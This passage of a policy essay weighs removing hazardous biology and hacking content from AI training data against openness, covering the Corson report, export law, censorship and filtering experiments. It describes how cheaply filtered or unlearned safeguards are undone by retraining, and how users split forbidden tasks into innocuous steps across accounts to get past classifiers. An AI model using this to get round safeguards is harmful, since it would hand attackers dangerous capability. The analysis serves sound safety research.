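Restricting access also burdens developers. A small academic group would have to pay for hosting and legal advice, and keep checking users after the student who built the tool had left. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), the University of Virginia academic says that promotion committees took years to start rewarding open-source software, and that most would not give the same credit for a tool with restricted access. Many journals and funders also require scientists to make their data and tools public.

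Defenders of managed access reply that an open model is little use to people without the computers or expertise to run it. An API provides both, so it could widen access in poorer countries. This argument is convincing for people who want to use a finished tool, but less so for those who want to study or adapt one. The argument also depends on someone paying for the service. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared research environment that small laboratories could use for a fee, and Carter and Butchello ask funders to offer cheap or free hosting. Without that money, the burden on small laboratories would be a strong reason to restrict very little.

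### Users whom nobody can check

Licensing works only if someone controls access, and nobody controls access to an open-weight model after its release. Refusals offer limited protection, since no open-weight model in BioTIER's tests refused even half of the questions it should have. For these models, developers can use grades only to decide, before release, what to leave out.

Removable modules could make that decision easier. A developer could delete the virology module from the public copy and keep the complete model behind an API. Open-weight developers already use filtering for a similar purpose. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), some have cited filtering to justify releasing weights.

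However, the missing knowledge may be cheap to restore. When Maiwald and colleagues retrained their filtered protein models on the viral sequences they had left out, even the largest recovered its performance for about $80 of computing time. This retraining requires the data, which is Bloomfield and colleagues' main argument for controlling data as well as models. But most of the viral sequences collected so far are already public, and the BDL framework does not restrict existing data. It could therefore keep future discoveries out of an open-weight model, but not the virology already online.

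Checks can fail even when a host controls access. Marshall and colleagues warn that verified scientists may share their passwords and impostors may pose as scientists. They also stress that it is harder to verify someone's intentions than their identity. A virologist with a genuine grant would pass every check in NTI's framework, whatever they planned to do. Monitoring may catch some misuse, but r will never be zero.

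### More grades, more boundaries

People who favour a single line between harmful and harmless could argue that grading only makes the task harder, because five data levels require four boundaries instead of one. Under the BDL framework, for example, a reviewer must decide whether a virus belongs to a family "likely to infect humans" or one "likely to cause pandemics in humans". Marshall and colleagues admit that their grading involves subjective judgement, even with three rounds of expert review. Carter and Butchello say that there is no established way to assign risk levels to biological tools, and that the organisations they interviewed often did it ad hoc.

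The objection is right that grading takes at least as much judgement. The expert board that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would spare individual reviewers some of it, but the board would have to make the same judgements when writing its rules.

Mistakes should usually do less damage when content is graded. If a reviewer puts a dataset in BDL-3 when it belongs in BDL-2, scientists must get approval for each use but can still do their work. With a single line between harmful and acceptable content, the same small error can remove the material from a model altogether.

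Mistakes at the bottom of the scale are more serious. Once a host has released a dataset as BDL-0, moving it to a higher level will not retrieve the copies people have already made. A cautious reviewer would therefore put doubtful data in BDL-1, where monitoring is fairly light, and lower the grade later if it proves harmless. Doing this for one dataset adds little burden, but if reviewers did it routinely, people would have to register to access much of the biology data that the framework is supposed to leave open.

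## The case for leaving published knowledge in

Grading content still requires someone to decide which published material is too dangerous for ordinary users. A third group would avoid making that decision during training. They think a model should learn whatever a reader could find in a library, and that safeguards should apply later, to the model's answers, its users or the physical materials an attacker would need. Much of their reasoning comes from an argument that American scientists and officials had about the Soviet Union in the 1980s.

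### The Corson report

In the early 1980s, officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American science to build better weapons. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by a National Academies panel, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel published its findings in 1982 as *Scientific Communication and National Security*, better known as the Corson report.

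The panel agreed that the country was losing important technology, but nobody could show it a documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a significant loss. The panel was confident that more had leaked through legal purchases of equipment, spying, illegal trade and resale by other countries. It added that the Soviet Union might still be trying to exploit universities, despite the lack of evidence.

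The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all four of these tests:

- The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Acquiring it would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
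- The United States is the only source, or any other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Research on monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that each bind to one target, moved quickly but failed the panel's test because the panel saw no way for it to produce a significant military advance. Aerodynamics had obvious military uses but was changing too slowly to give anyone a near-term advantage. Part of microelectronics was the most visible field that might pass. Even there, the panel would have allowed only mild restrictions on work that did not merit classification. The government could bar citizens of certain countries from working on a project and take 60 days to comment on a manuscript, but it could not order changes.

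The fourth test matters most for training data. If a developer has collected a document from the open web, other people can almost certainly get it too. A developer who applied the Corson tests to a web collection would therefore remove almost nothing. Unpublished laboratory data could still pass all four tests, and the Biosecurity Data Level proposal is meant to control new data of this kind.

The panel also thought that secrecy would damage American science. Researchers who publish openly get their mistakes corrected, and the best students may avoid a field where they cannot publish. The panel's main example was the transistor. American companies had shared information about it freely in the early 1950s, and the panel credited this with the country's later lead in electronics. It called its preferred strategy "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead by discovering and building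 things faster than the country's rivals. The Soviet Union would learn from American papers, but American industry would use them sooner.

This reasoning is less convincing for pandemics. Having better vaccine designers than an attacker doesn't protect a country the way having better radar does, because many people can die before a vaccine is ready. The panel was also reassured that Soviet weapons designers were cautious and that secrecy separated them from Soviet scientists, but a small group of attackers would not have those handicaps.

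### Classification and the public-domain exemption

The Reagan administration adopted much of the panel's approach three years later. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, covers federally funded fundamental research, which it defines as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. These results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and if national security requires control, the government must classify them. The funding agency must consider classification before it awards a grant and periodically review its grants afterwards.

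The boundary is clear when classification is the only way to restrict research. Officials have to decide that a project is dangerous and take responsibility for the decision, and scientists can publish any work that officials have not classified. However, the directive allows other restrictions if they are "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and export controls are based on statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that a careful reading of the directive and its covering memorandum revealed a loophole.

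Export law has its own exemption for published information. The National Academies' Corson panel recommended in 1982 that unclassified information already available inside the country should not need an individual licence. The current rule, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, exempts most unclassified technology and software once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its distribution. Public libraries, open conferences, public websites and journals that anyone can buy all count. A scientist can also send an unpublished manuscript or dataset to a foreign journal without a licence if they intend the information to become public once the journal accepts it. Nearly everything in a web collection would qualify, including the virology papers that a strict filter removes.

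The rule has two exceptions, one for certain encryption software and one for computer files posted online that someone could load straight into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun. A book on gunsmithing remains exempt, since a reader has to understand it and acquire some skill before making anything. A trained model is hard to place between the book and the file, because it can explain a technique but also do some of the work itself.

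These rules limit what governments can restrict, and they do not require developers to train on anything. If a company leaves a library book out of its training data, everyone can still read it. The legal tradition therefore supports leaving published knowledge in mainly because it reflects the considered judgement of people who had to weigh openness against security. It also supports strict control of materials, since the exemption covers only information and software.

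### The *Bernstein* case

The best-known legal challenge to controls on publishing knowledge concerned encryption, which American export rules once treated as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing the method. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them. Officials said he needed one for the paper, the code and a set of instructions in English. After he sued in 1995, they dropped their claim over the paper.

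Snuffle was partly a protest against where the government had drawn the line. The rules covered encryption software but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output from which nobody can work out the original. Bernstein thought anyone could build an encryption system from a public hash function, and Snuffle showed how in fewer than four printed pages. The code did not include a hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one. Any list of forbidden items has this weakness, because people can combine permitted items into a forbidden one.

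Under the rules that replaced the State Department's, an exporter could send a printed copy of encryption code abroad without a licence but needed one to send the same code on a floppy disk.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint, a kind of censorship that American courts seldom allow. The only standard for refusing a licence was whether officials thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. Officials had 90 days to decide but could refer a case to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants who were refused a licence could not challenge the decision in court. The judges also cited evidence that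 some people in the field had begun to censor themselves.

Judge T. G. Nelson disagreed. He accepted that academics sometimes use code to discuss ideas, but argued that most people want encryption code to encrypt their messages. He thought exporting it was more like supplying a tool than publishing an article. The majority replied that speech does not lose its protection just because it also has a practical function, but stressed that much software expresses nothing.

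The court withdrew the ruling later in 1999 to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 a judge ended the case, ruling that Bernstein lacked standing to sue. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) reported that a government lawyer had by then promised that officials would not enforce several of the remaining rules. In a separate case, the Sixth Circuit did hold that the First Amendment protects source code, according to a news story reposted on the mailing list Information Security News.

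For people who would leave published science in training data, the case matters because the government misjudged who needed the knowledge. Officials restricted encryption to keep foreign governments, terrorists and criminals from hiding their messages. The court's majority pointed out that ordinary people also needed it to protect phone calls, emails and credit card numbers. A developer who excludes virology today could similarly misjudge who will need it in ten years.

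### Picking out the dangerous data

The National Academies argued in 2025 that developers cannot easily tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. Developers therefore cannot identify, in advance, a few data points whose removal would stop a model from predicting what makes a virus more virulent while still letting it predict whether a vaccine made from a virus is harmless. Their main option is to exclude "large swaths" of data. But the best models depend on using all available data, so the Academies concluded that broad exclusions would probably hinder research and were impractical. They recommended that the government pay for more public biological datasets.

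Predicting which variants of a virus are mild is hard to separate from predicting which are severe. Suppose a model has learned to rank a thousand variants from mildest to most severe. A vaccine designer could use the ranking to find the mildest variants, and an attacker could use it to find the most severe. Every measurement in the training data helped the model identify both, so a developer cannot remove only the dangerous ability by deleting some of the measurements.

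The argument works well for models that learn from sequences and measurements, but less clearly for chatbots, which learn from prose. An expert might recognise a page of instructions for a dangerous procedure and remove it while leaving the rest of the biology text in. The claim that broad exclusions are impractical also seems too strong. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3 left out large groups of viruses and still produced useful models. Both models became worse at tasks involving viruses, however, and the Academies' case depends on how much that loss matters.

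### Controlling answers instead of training data

If developers can only exclude data in bulk, a safeguard on the model's answers lets them change their minds about what is harmful without repeating pretraining. A company that regretted treating viral vectors as harmful, for example, would only have to retrain its safety classifier. It could also add a new danger to the classifier, whereas excluding more data would not remove what a finished model has already learned.

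*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) supports this point by comparing the main methods of control.

| | Pretraining filter | Later training, such as refusals | Controls on a running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise needed | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
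| Ease of changing it | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of the change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

The last row shows the disadvantage of a classifier, which is that it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, so a user who gets past the classifier can reach all of it. The National Academies describe how a user might do this by splitting a forbidden task into small steps that each look harmless. A classifier that reads whole conversations could catch some of these attempts, but a patient attacker could spread the steps over several accounts.

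Supporters would therefore add checks on users and controls on materials. A person who has obtained a harmful design still has to build and test it, and the Academies expect both stages to remain significant barriers. Controls on materials also work whether the attacker got the information from a chatbot, a library or a colleague. But if one supplier fails to check an order and the attacker already has expert advice, no other safeguard may be left.

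### The censorship argument

Ball and Hackemann's main concern is political. They argue that the methods developers use to make models safe work equally well for censorship, because filters and refusal datasets can target any content, harmful or not. Whoever defines harm decides whether these methods protect people or keep them ignorant. A government could begin by banning bomb-making instructions and later extend "harmful content" to cover what its critics say, perhaps in the name of national security.

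They accept that societies disagree about where free speech should end, so they define misuse narrowly. A restriction counts as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge it. Removing instructions for nerve agents presumably would not violate human rights. A secret blocklist that also removed vaccine research might count as misuse under the second criterion, at least if the company had chosen it for its own convenience.

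Pretraining filters need the most money and expertise, which limits who can misuse them, but they also have the deepest effect. A model trained on no text about an event cannot describe it unless someone supplies the missing information. Filtering can also affect models that the censor does not control. Ball and Hackemann cite research in which Western models gave censored answers when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government had shaped so much of the available text. A safety filter's effects could spread the same way. If one group published a popular training collection without its virology papers, other developers might use it for years without knowing what was missing.

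### China's controls on generative AI

China offers the clearest test of the argument because its government already requires developers to control political content. Measures issued in 2023 require AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values" and prohibit content that threatens national unity, social stability or the government's authority, or that harms the nation's image. They define prohibited content by its effects, in much vaguer terms than "reasonably anticipated", the phrase that biosecurity researchers complain about.

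Chinese developers apply such rules much as Western developers apply rules about weapons. Ball and Hackemann cite press reports that companies first remove problematic material from their training data and build a list of forbidden keywords. The internet regulator reportedly makes each company prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether its model gives safe answers. It also requires 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" of approved material for training models. In 2023 the authorities blocked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets.

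A Chinese company's keyword list and a Western biology blocklist are the same kind of program, and replacing one list with the other would take almost no work. This similarity supports Ball and Hackemann's claim that the methods can serve any purpose, but it is weaker evidence that safety research is to blame for the censorship. China was censoring search engines and social media long before chatbots existed, and keyword lists are not new. Better classifiers could still help a censor remove whole viewpoints that keywords would miss.

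China's example also complicates the case for moving safeguards from training data to outputs, because censors control outputs too. Journalists from the *Financial Times* watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Ball and Hackemann give an American example, in which changes to the hidden instructions for Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, apparently moved its answers towards his political views. Output controls are easy to change, which helps a company correct a mistake but also helps an owner or government pursue a political aim.

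If knowledge is left in a model, users may be able to recover it even when safeguards block it. Ball and Hackemann describe, without endorsing, a libertarian view that jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, are a kind of "freedom insurance". A Chinese student might use one to ask about the Tiananmen Square massacre, much as people use virtual private networks to reach blocked websites. But an attacker could usually use the same trick to ask how to make a virus more dangerous.

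A narrow, public definition of harm would reduce the political risk without leaving everything in the training data. A rule about "threats to society" could easily be stretched to cover an election, which would be difficult with a rule about methods for making pathogens spread more easily. Ball and Hackemann do not ask developers to stop filtering or to abandon safety research, which they consider necessary. They want companies to disclose their methods and data, at least to independent auditors, and they want users to have a choice of competing models. They acknowledge that neither proposal would help much in a country whose government is the censor.

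### A library that answers questions

People who would restrict training data reply that a model is very different from a library. A reader has to find the right books, notice where they disagree and work out what they leave out. Howard Morland needed months to do this for the hydrogen bomb. A model has already been trained on the books, can put scattered facts together in seconds, and can explain any step a user does not understand.

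The Corson report gives this reply some unexpected support. The 1982 National Academies panel was relaxed about published science partly because it thought papers rarely convey know-how, the practical techniques that people learn by working alongside an expert for a long time. The panel worried less about a foreign visitor who attended a lecture or glanced at equipment than about one who spent months inside a research project. Getting a chatbot's help through months of failed experiments is more like the second case. The chatbot cannot physically demonstrate a technique, but it can look at a photograph of a failed culture and suggest what went wrong.

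Defenders of open training can answer that if the danger comes from the model's conversations, developers should control those conversations. This is a good answer when a company keeps the model on its own computers. The company can see a user return to the same procedure week after week, which a librarian probably would not notice, and it can close the account.

### Models with public weights

The answer fails once a developer publishes the weights, because users can then run the model without the safety classifier, train away its refusals, and make requests that nobody else sees. If someone stole a private model's weights, the result would be the same, although the developer would have tried to prevent the theft.

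A developer who wants to publish the weights of a model trained on all published virology then has two arguments left. One is that controls on materials will stop an attacker, which leaves prevention entirely to suppliers and laboratories. The other is that the model adds little to what people can already find in a library. That claim was more plausible for early chatbots, which often got technical details wrong. Developers now promote their models as research assistants that save scientists a great deal of time, and a model that saves time for a vaccine designer could also save time for an attacker.

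The alternative is to leave the knowledge in and keep the weights private. Scientists could then ask about anything found in a library, but only through companies that could monitor their questions, change the rules or withdraw access. Ball and Hackemann already worry that a few companies dominate the market. If every model with full knowledge of biology had to stay on a company's computers, a policy meant to keep knowledge open would give those companies more control over it.

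## Whether removing the content removes the capability

Excluding a field from the training data is worthwhile only if it makes a model less able to help an attacker. Licensing depends on this too, because a public version of a model is safer than the licensed one only if it actually lacks the restricted knowledge. If removal achieves little, the case for leaving published knowledge in is much stronger.

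A model's test score straight after training only partly shows whether removing the content removed the capability. An attacker can retrain an open-weight model on the missing subject or put the missing facts in a prompt, and a capable model may work out some of what it never read. Five projects between August 2025 and October 2026 measured the effects of removal for scientific text, protein sequences and hacking.

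### Why Anthropic called 2.9 points a 33% reduction

Chen and colleagues trained Anthropic's models in pairs, one on the full collection and one on the filtered version. They replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool so both models saw the same number of examples. At their chosen threshold, filtering lowered accuracy on the hazardous WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points).

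That is a fall of 2.9 points, which the team described as a 33% reduction. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would still get about 25% right by guessing. Chen and colleagues counted only the accuracy above that level:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model kept about 67% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing and lost the other 33%.

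If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random from four options, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. The ordinary model's accuracy of 33.7% then means that it knew 11.6% of the answers, and the filtered model's 30.8% means that it knew 7.7%. By this estimate, the filter removed a third of the known answers, but the ordinary model knew few to begin with. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a model that knows most of them.

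Random guessing may also be the wrong baseline. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. If some of the filtered model's remaining 5.8 points came from clues like answer length, the filter removed more than a third of the actual knowledge.

Chen and colleagues tried a range of thresholds, and the main drawback of filtering too aggressively was lower performance on harmless chemistry and biology. They did not test whether someone could restore the lost knowledge by retraining the model or adding information to a prompt.

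### Retraining on the removed subject

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering out the content removes the capability. They trained their unfiltered model until it answered half of the public WMDP biology questions correctly, then measured all their models on stricter versions of the test. One version dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868 questions. Another had the model rate each possible answer separately so it could not compare them. The filtered models scored at about chance on this second version and showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge.

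To simulate an attack, the team then retrained the models on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments to the weights), whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred. Circuit breaking, the unlearning technique the team used for comparison, quickly stopped working even when the retraining text came from Wikipedia and had nothing to do with biology. The same retraining did not change the filtered models' scores. Circuit breaking had apparently only suppressed knowledge that was still in the weights, while the filtered models had little of that knowledge.

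This is a big improvement, but the retraining takes little computing power. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of one such run at about $50 and conclude that someone could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues' models had not fully regained the capability when the run ended, so a full recovery may cost more. But the researchers accept that anyone who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands.

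O'Brien and colleagues' better argument is that an attacker needs good text on the missing subject, and they suggest that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require an expert. This is plausible for unpublished or scattered know-how, but less convincing for published papers, because one person can assemble a collection and share it with everyone else.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the removed knowledge with false information. They had a language model rewrite the removed papers to include errors, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. This was no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the models learned enough biological vocabulary from the false papers to exploit clues in the test.

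The team used the full blocklist for most of the training of both main filtered models, so all these results reflect a broad definition of harmful content. The experiment does not show whether a model trained with a much narrower filter would have resisted retraining equally well.

### Supplying the facts in a prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models use facts that a user supplies. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of the removed papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert working from memory but trivial for one with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

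Circuit breaking, by contrast, interfered with the model's use of the abstract but did not withstand retraining. Models with both safeguards resisted either attack alone, but no model resisted an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the abstract.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues thought that a model with a search tool would add little, because a person who can search for a passage can also read it. This argument is reasonable for a chatbot that answers one question at a time, but weaker for current models, which can search a large literature, compare what they find and carry out long tasks with the results.

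The test was easy, however, because each question required reading only one short abstract. Someone planning an attack would have to combine many papers and notice which ones were wrong, and a model with no background in virology might do that badly. If so, a wide exclusion that also removes the background would protect better than a narrow one that removes only the most dangerous details when a user supplies the missing facts, though nobody in these five projects tested this.

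### Removing passages instead of whole documents

A document filter has to keep or remove a whole page, so if a travel article has one paragraph on malaria tablets, the filter must either keep that paragraph or discard the entire article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford removed only the tokens about medicine, which they used as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

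In one version of the method, the model could still read the medical tokens as context but did not learn to predict them. A stricter version also replaced those tokens with a blank marker. Rathi and Radford estimated that an ordinary model could predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model using about 1/7,000 of the original amount of computing after strict token removal, and about 1/30 after document filtering.

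The gap is probably so large because models learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, learned some French from phrases quoted on those pages. A document filter leaves many such fragments in the training data when the rest of the page is about something else.

The difference was smaller on some other tests. Both kinds of filtering brought scores on two sets of medical exam questions down to about chance. When the models wrote their own answers to common health questions, the token-filtered ones were correct about a tenth as often as the ordinary model. One of them listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. Document filtering had a milder effect. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology and did not change scores in more distant subjects.

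These results complicate the choice between a wide and a narrow boundary, because a developer who removes tokens instead of whole documents loses less harmless material at any given width. Rathi and Radford tested removing between 3% and 50% of tokens. For the same loss of capability in medicine, removing tokens always reduced capability in biology less than removing documents did.

When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. To avoid missing text, they lowered the threshold until the filter caught nearly all the medical text, along with a lot of harmless text. Large enough models could then relearn most of the harmless subjects from what remained, although the more aggressive filters reduced performance on all subjects. These experiments support the decision by O'Brien and colleagues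 to err towards removing too much.

The breadth of the filter may also help explain why the two teams got different results on retraining. O'Brien and colleagues found document filtering more than ten times as resistant to retraining as the best later safeguards. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much retraining text as undoing a standard unlearning method, while undoing strict token removal took 13 times as much. The teams worked with different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods, so the figures are not directly comparable. But Rathi and Radford set their main document filter to balance false alarms against misses, so it probably left more of the subject in the training data than a deliberately broad blocklist would.

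Excluding a wide range of content makes it harder to train a model later to refuse only some of it. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the strictly token-filtered model refused twice as often as the ordinary one, without refusing more of the harmless requests. It could recognise unfamiliar material, but filtered models were poor at telling one removed subject from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. A developer who excluded all of virology could therefore train a model to refuse the whole field fairly easily, but would struggle to make it answer questions about vaccines while refusing those about making viruses more dangerous.

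### Wider and narrower exclusions of viral proteins

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, excluding progressively broader sets of data, each containing everything in the narrower ones. The table gives results for the 650-million-weight models. The third column is calculated from the team's reported prediction errors. The last column covers a different task, predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch each other.

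| Proteins removed | Share of training data | Fall in the typical probability given to the correct building block of a viral protein | Fall in precision when predicting contacts in viral proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| From virus families that infect people | 0.11% | about 10% | 0.4 points |
| From all viruses | 0.88% | about 12% | 1.7 points |
| From all viruses, plus similar proteins from other organisms | 4.77% | about 15% | 3.6 points |

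The widest exclusion removed 42 times as much data as the narrowest. Its effect was only 1.6 times as large on the basic prediction task but nearly nine times as large on the contact task, so the narrowest exclusion achieved most of the widest one's effect on the first task and little of it on the second. A developer who looked at only one of these tasks could easily choose the wrong width.

None of the exclusions made predictions about non-viral proteins much worse. This case is unusually favourable to excluding content broadly, and the result may not carry over to text, where virology shares its vocabulary and methods with much of medicine.

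The team trained 3-billion-parameter models only with the two widest exclusions. Leaving out all viral proteins lowered the average correlation on 31 viral mutation tests by 0.124. The six retrovirus tests accounted for just over half of that drop, while scores on the nine influenza-family tests barely changed.

The influenza result has two possible explanations. The ordinary model may never have been good at influenza, so the filter had almost nothing to remove and might matter more in a better model. Or the model's ability may have come largely from non-viral proteins, so removing influenza data would not help much at any model size. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering generally harmed predictions most for the virus families that the ordinary model predicted best, which favours the first explanation. But filtering harmed predictions of a viral protein's stability less than predictions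 of how well the virus would do, so some abilities probably transfer from other proteins.

A filter could look effective on average across viral proteins while hardly affecting its intended targets, the viruses that most concern governments. Maiwald and colleagues grouped the human-infecting viruses on the Australia Group's list and the American select agent lists, but they did not train a model with only those viruses removed from its data. When they removed all viruses from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model, the listed viruses made up 15% of the test sequences but accounted for less than 6% of the total increase in prediction error.

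When the team removed only some virus families from the training data, performance fell mainly on those families, and the model did not make up the loss by training on the remaining viruses. This is at least encouraging for narrow restrictions such as the Biosecurity Data Levels.

The protection was cheap to undo. The most expensive recovery the team measured cost at most about $80 in computing, and regaining only the ability to rank mutations cost about $16 to $23 at the same prices. Further training on material the filter had allowed also closed between a third and two thirds of the original gap on viral mutations, depending on the test. So keeping the excluded data secret would slow a recovery but not entirely prevent it.

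### Hacking and other skills

The Chinese developer Moonshot noticed that a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Before publishing the model's weights in November 2026, Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary coding.

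Its test asked models to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
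| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the security material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker would still have a model that solved four tasks in five. The new model gained 47.7 points on its predecessor with the removal and would have gained 57.2 without it, so about five sixths of the improvement remained.

Some of the surviving skill may come from security text that Moonshot's filter missed, or from the older base model's training data. The most likely source is general programming training. Finding a flaw that an attacker can use involves reading unfamiliar code, working out what it does with unexpected input, and trying things until something works. Programmers do the same when they fix bugs, and Moonshot wanted the model to keep that ability.

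Outside testing supports the view that a lot of skill remained. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British institute AISI, reports that the released model matched Anthropic's June 2026 model on three simulated company networks. AISI had no unfiltered version for comparison, so its result doesn't show how much capability the removal took away. The low score for the predecessor, Kimi K3, also looks credible, since CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, gave it 32% on a different test of writing exploits.

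Moonshot's definition of harm was also unusual because it compared the model with others and set no fixed limit on what the model may do. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Under this definition, the permitted level of hacking ability rises whenever a competitor releases a better model. Moonshot can say that it met its aim, because better closed models already existed. But AISI calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach its level, and people can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

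### Facts, skills and biological data

The results differ partly because the projects removed different things. Filtering is best suited to specific scientific facts, because each appears in a limited number of documents and a model trained on none of them usually cannot produce it. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such facts with toxic language, which requires no precise knowledge. Two other teams filtered out toxic text and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers, perhaps because a model needs some examples of bad behaviour to recognise it.

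Hacking requires some facts, such as how a particular program handles memory, but the hard part is a general skill that a model can develop from harmless examples. Similarly, Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier, which detects text containing medical knowledge, could miss the text that contributes most to a capability, because that text may contain no medical knowledge.

Protein models learn statistical patterns from large numbers of sequences, so no single sequence matters much. But in Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, models had to learn each virus family mostly from that family's own data. A family is also easy to identify from database records, so developers can define narrowly what to remove, with few of the doubtful cases that arise with text.

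For facts, these results favour a narrow definition of harmful content and a low threshold for removing it. Definition and threshold are easy to confuse because both affect how much a filter removes. A developer can limit the definition to methods for making pathogens more dangerous and still filter aggressively for that subject, accepting many false alarms. Widening the definition to all of virology would also remove background knowledge, which might make supplied facts harder to use, but these experiments do not show that this would work.

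A narrow definition of harmful hacking content leaves most of the skill in the model. A definition wide enough to remove the skill would probably have to cover debugging and much of ordinary programming, which few developers would accept. Controlling access to the model or monitoring its use looks more promising, although neither is possible once the weights are public.

How broadly to filter biological data depends on which ability a developer wants to prevent. Removing the virus families that infect people caused most of the performance loss on one task and almost none on another. A developer would need to test the model on the specific viruses and predictions that cause concern, because an average over all viruses would be misleading.

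### Larger models

Filtering had a greater effect on larger models in experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Maiwald and colleagues. As models grew, ordinary ones learned much more about the removed subject, while filtered ones improved slowly. When Maiwald and colleagues increased model size from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered model improved only 36% as much as the ordinary model on viral mutations, compared with 99% as much on non-viral ones. The removed capability was also harder to recover in larger models.

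If this trend continued, filtering would be far more valuable for the largest models than it was in these experiments. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that a filter misses or from a handful of documents in a prompt. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly 3 trillion weights and is about 400 times the size of O'Brien and colleagues' models, kept most of its hacking ability after Moonshot tried to remove it. That result doesn't settle whether the trend reverses, because Moonshot targeted a skill and did so late in training. Nobody has published a comparable test of a model that size trained without any of the dangerous biology.

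## What over-inclusion costs science

Filtering text worked best in these experiments when developers accepted many false alarms. The harm from those false alarms depends on what the wrongly removed documents contain, and developers have published little about that. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that companies that mentioned filtering out harmful content had not said precisely what they removed. Their paper prints 12 documents that one of their weaker filters removed from the last part of training, two picked at random from each of six sources.

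### Twelve removed documents

| Source | What the two documents were about |
|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Whether infections cause Crohn's disease; gene regulation in hepatitis B patients |
| Web pages | Lung-transplant rejection in mice; oil prices |
| Wikipedia | A college basketball tournament in 2020; antibiotics that combine two ingredients |
| Question-and-answer sites | A common error in sequencing single cells; how to make a computer program hard to copy |
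| Exercises in following instructions | Translations into French, one of them on drought monitoring; a summary of a news article on deadly viruses |
| Science questions with answers | Protein levels in prostate cancer; changing amoxicillin to overcome resistance |

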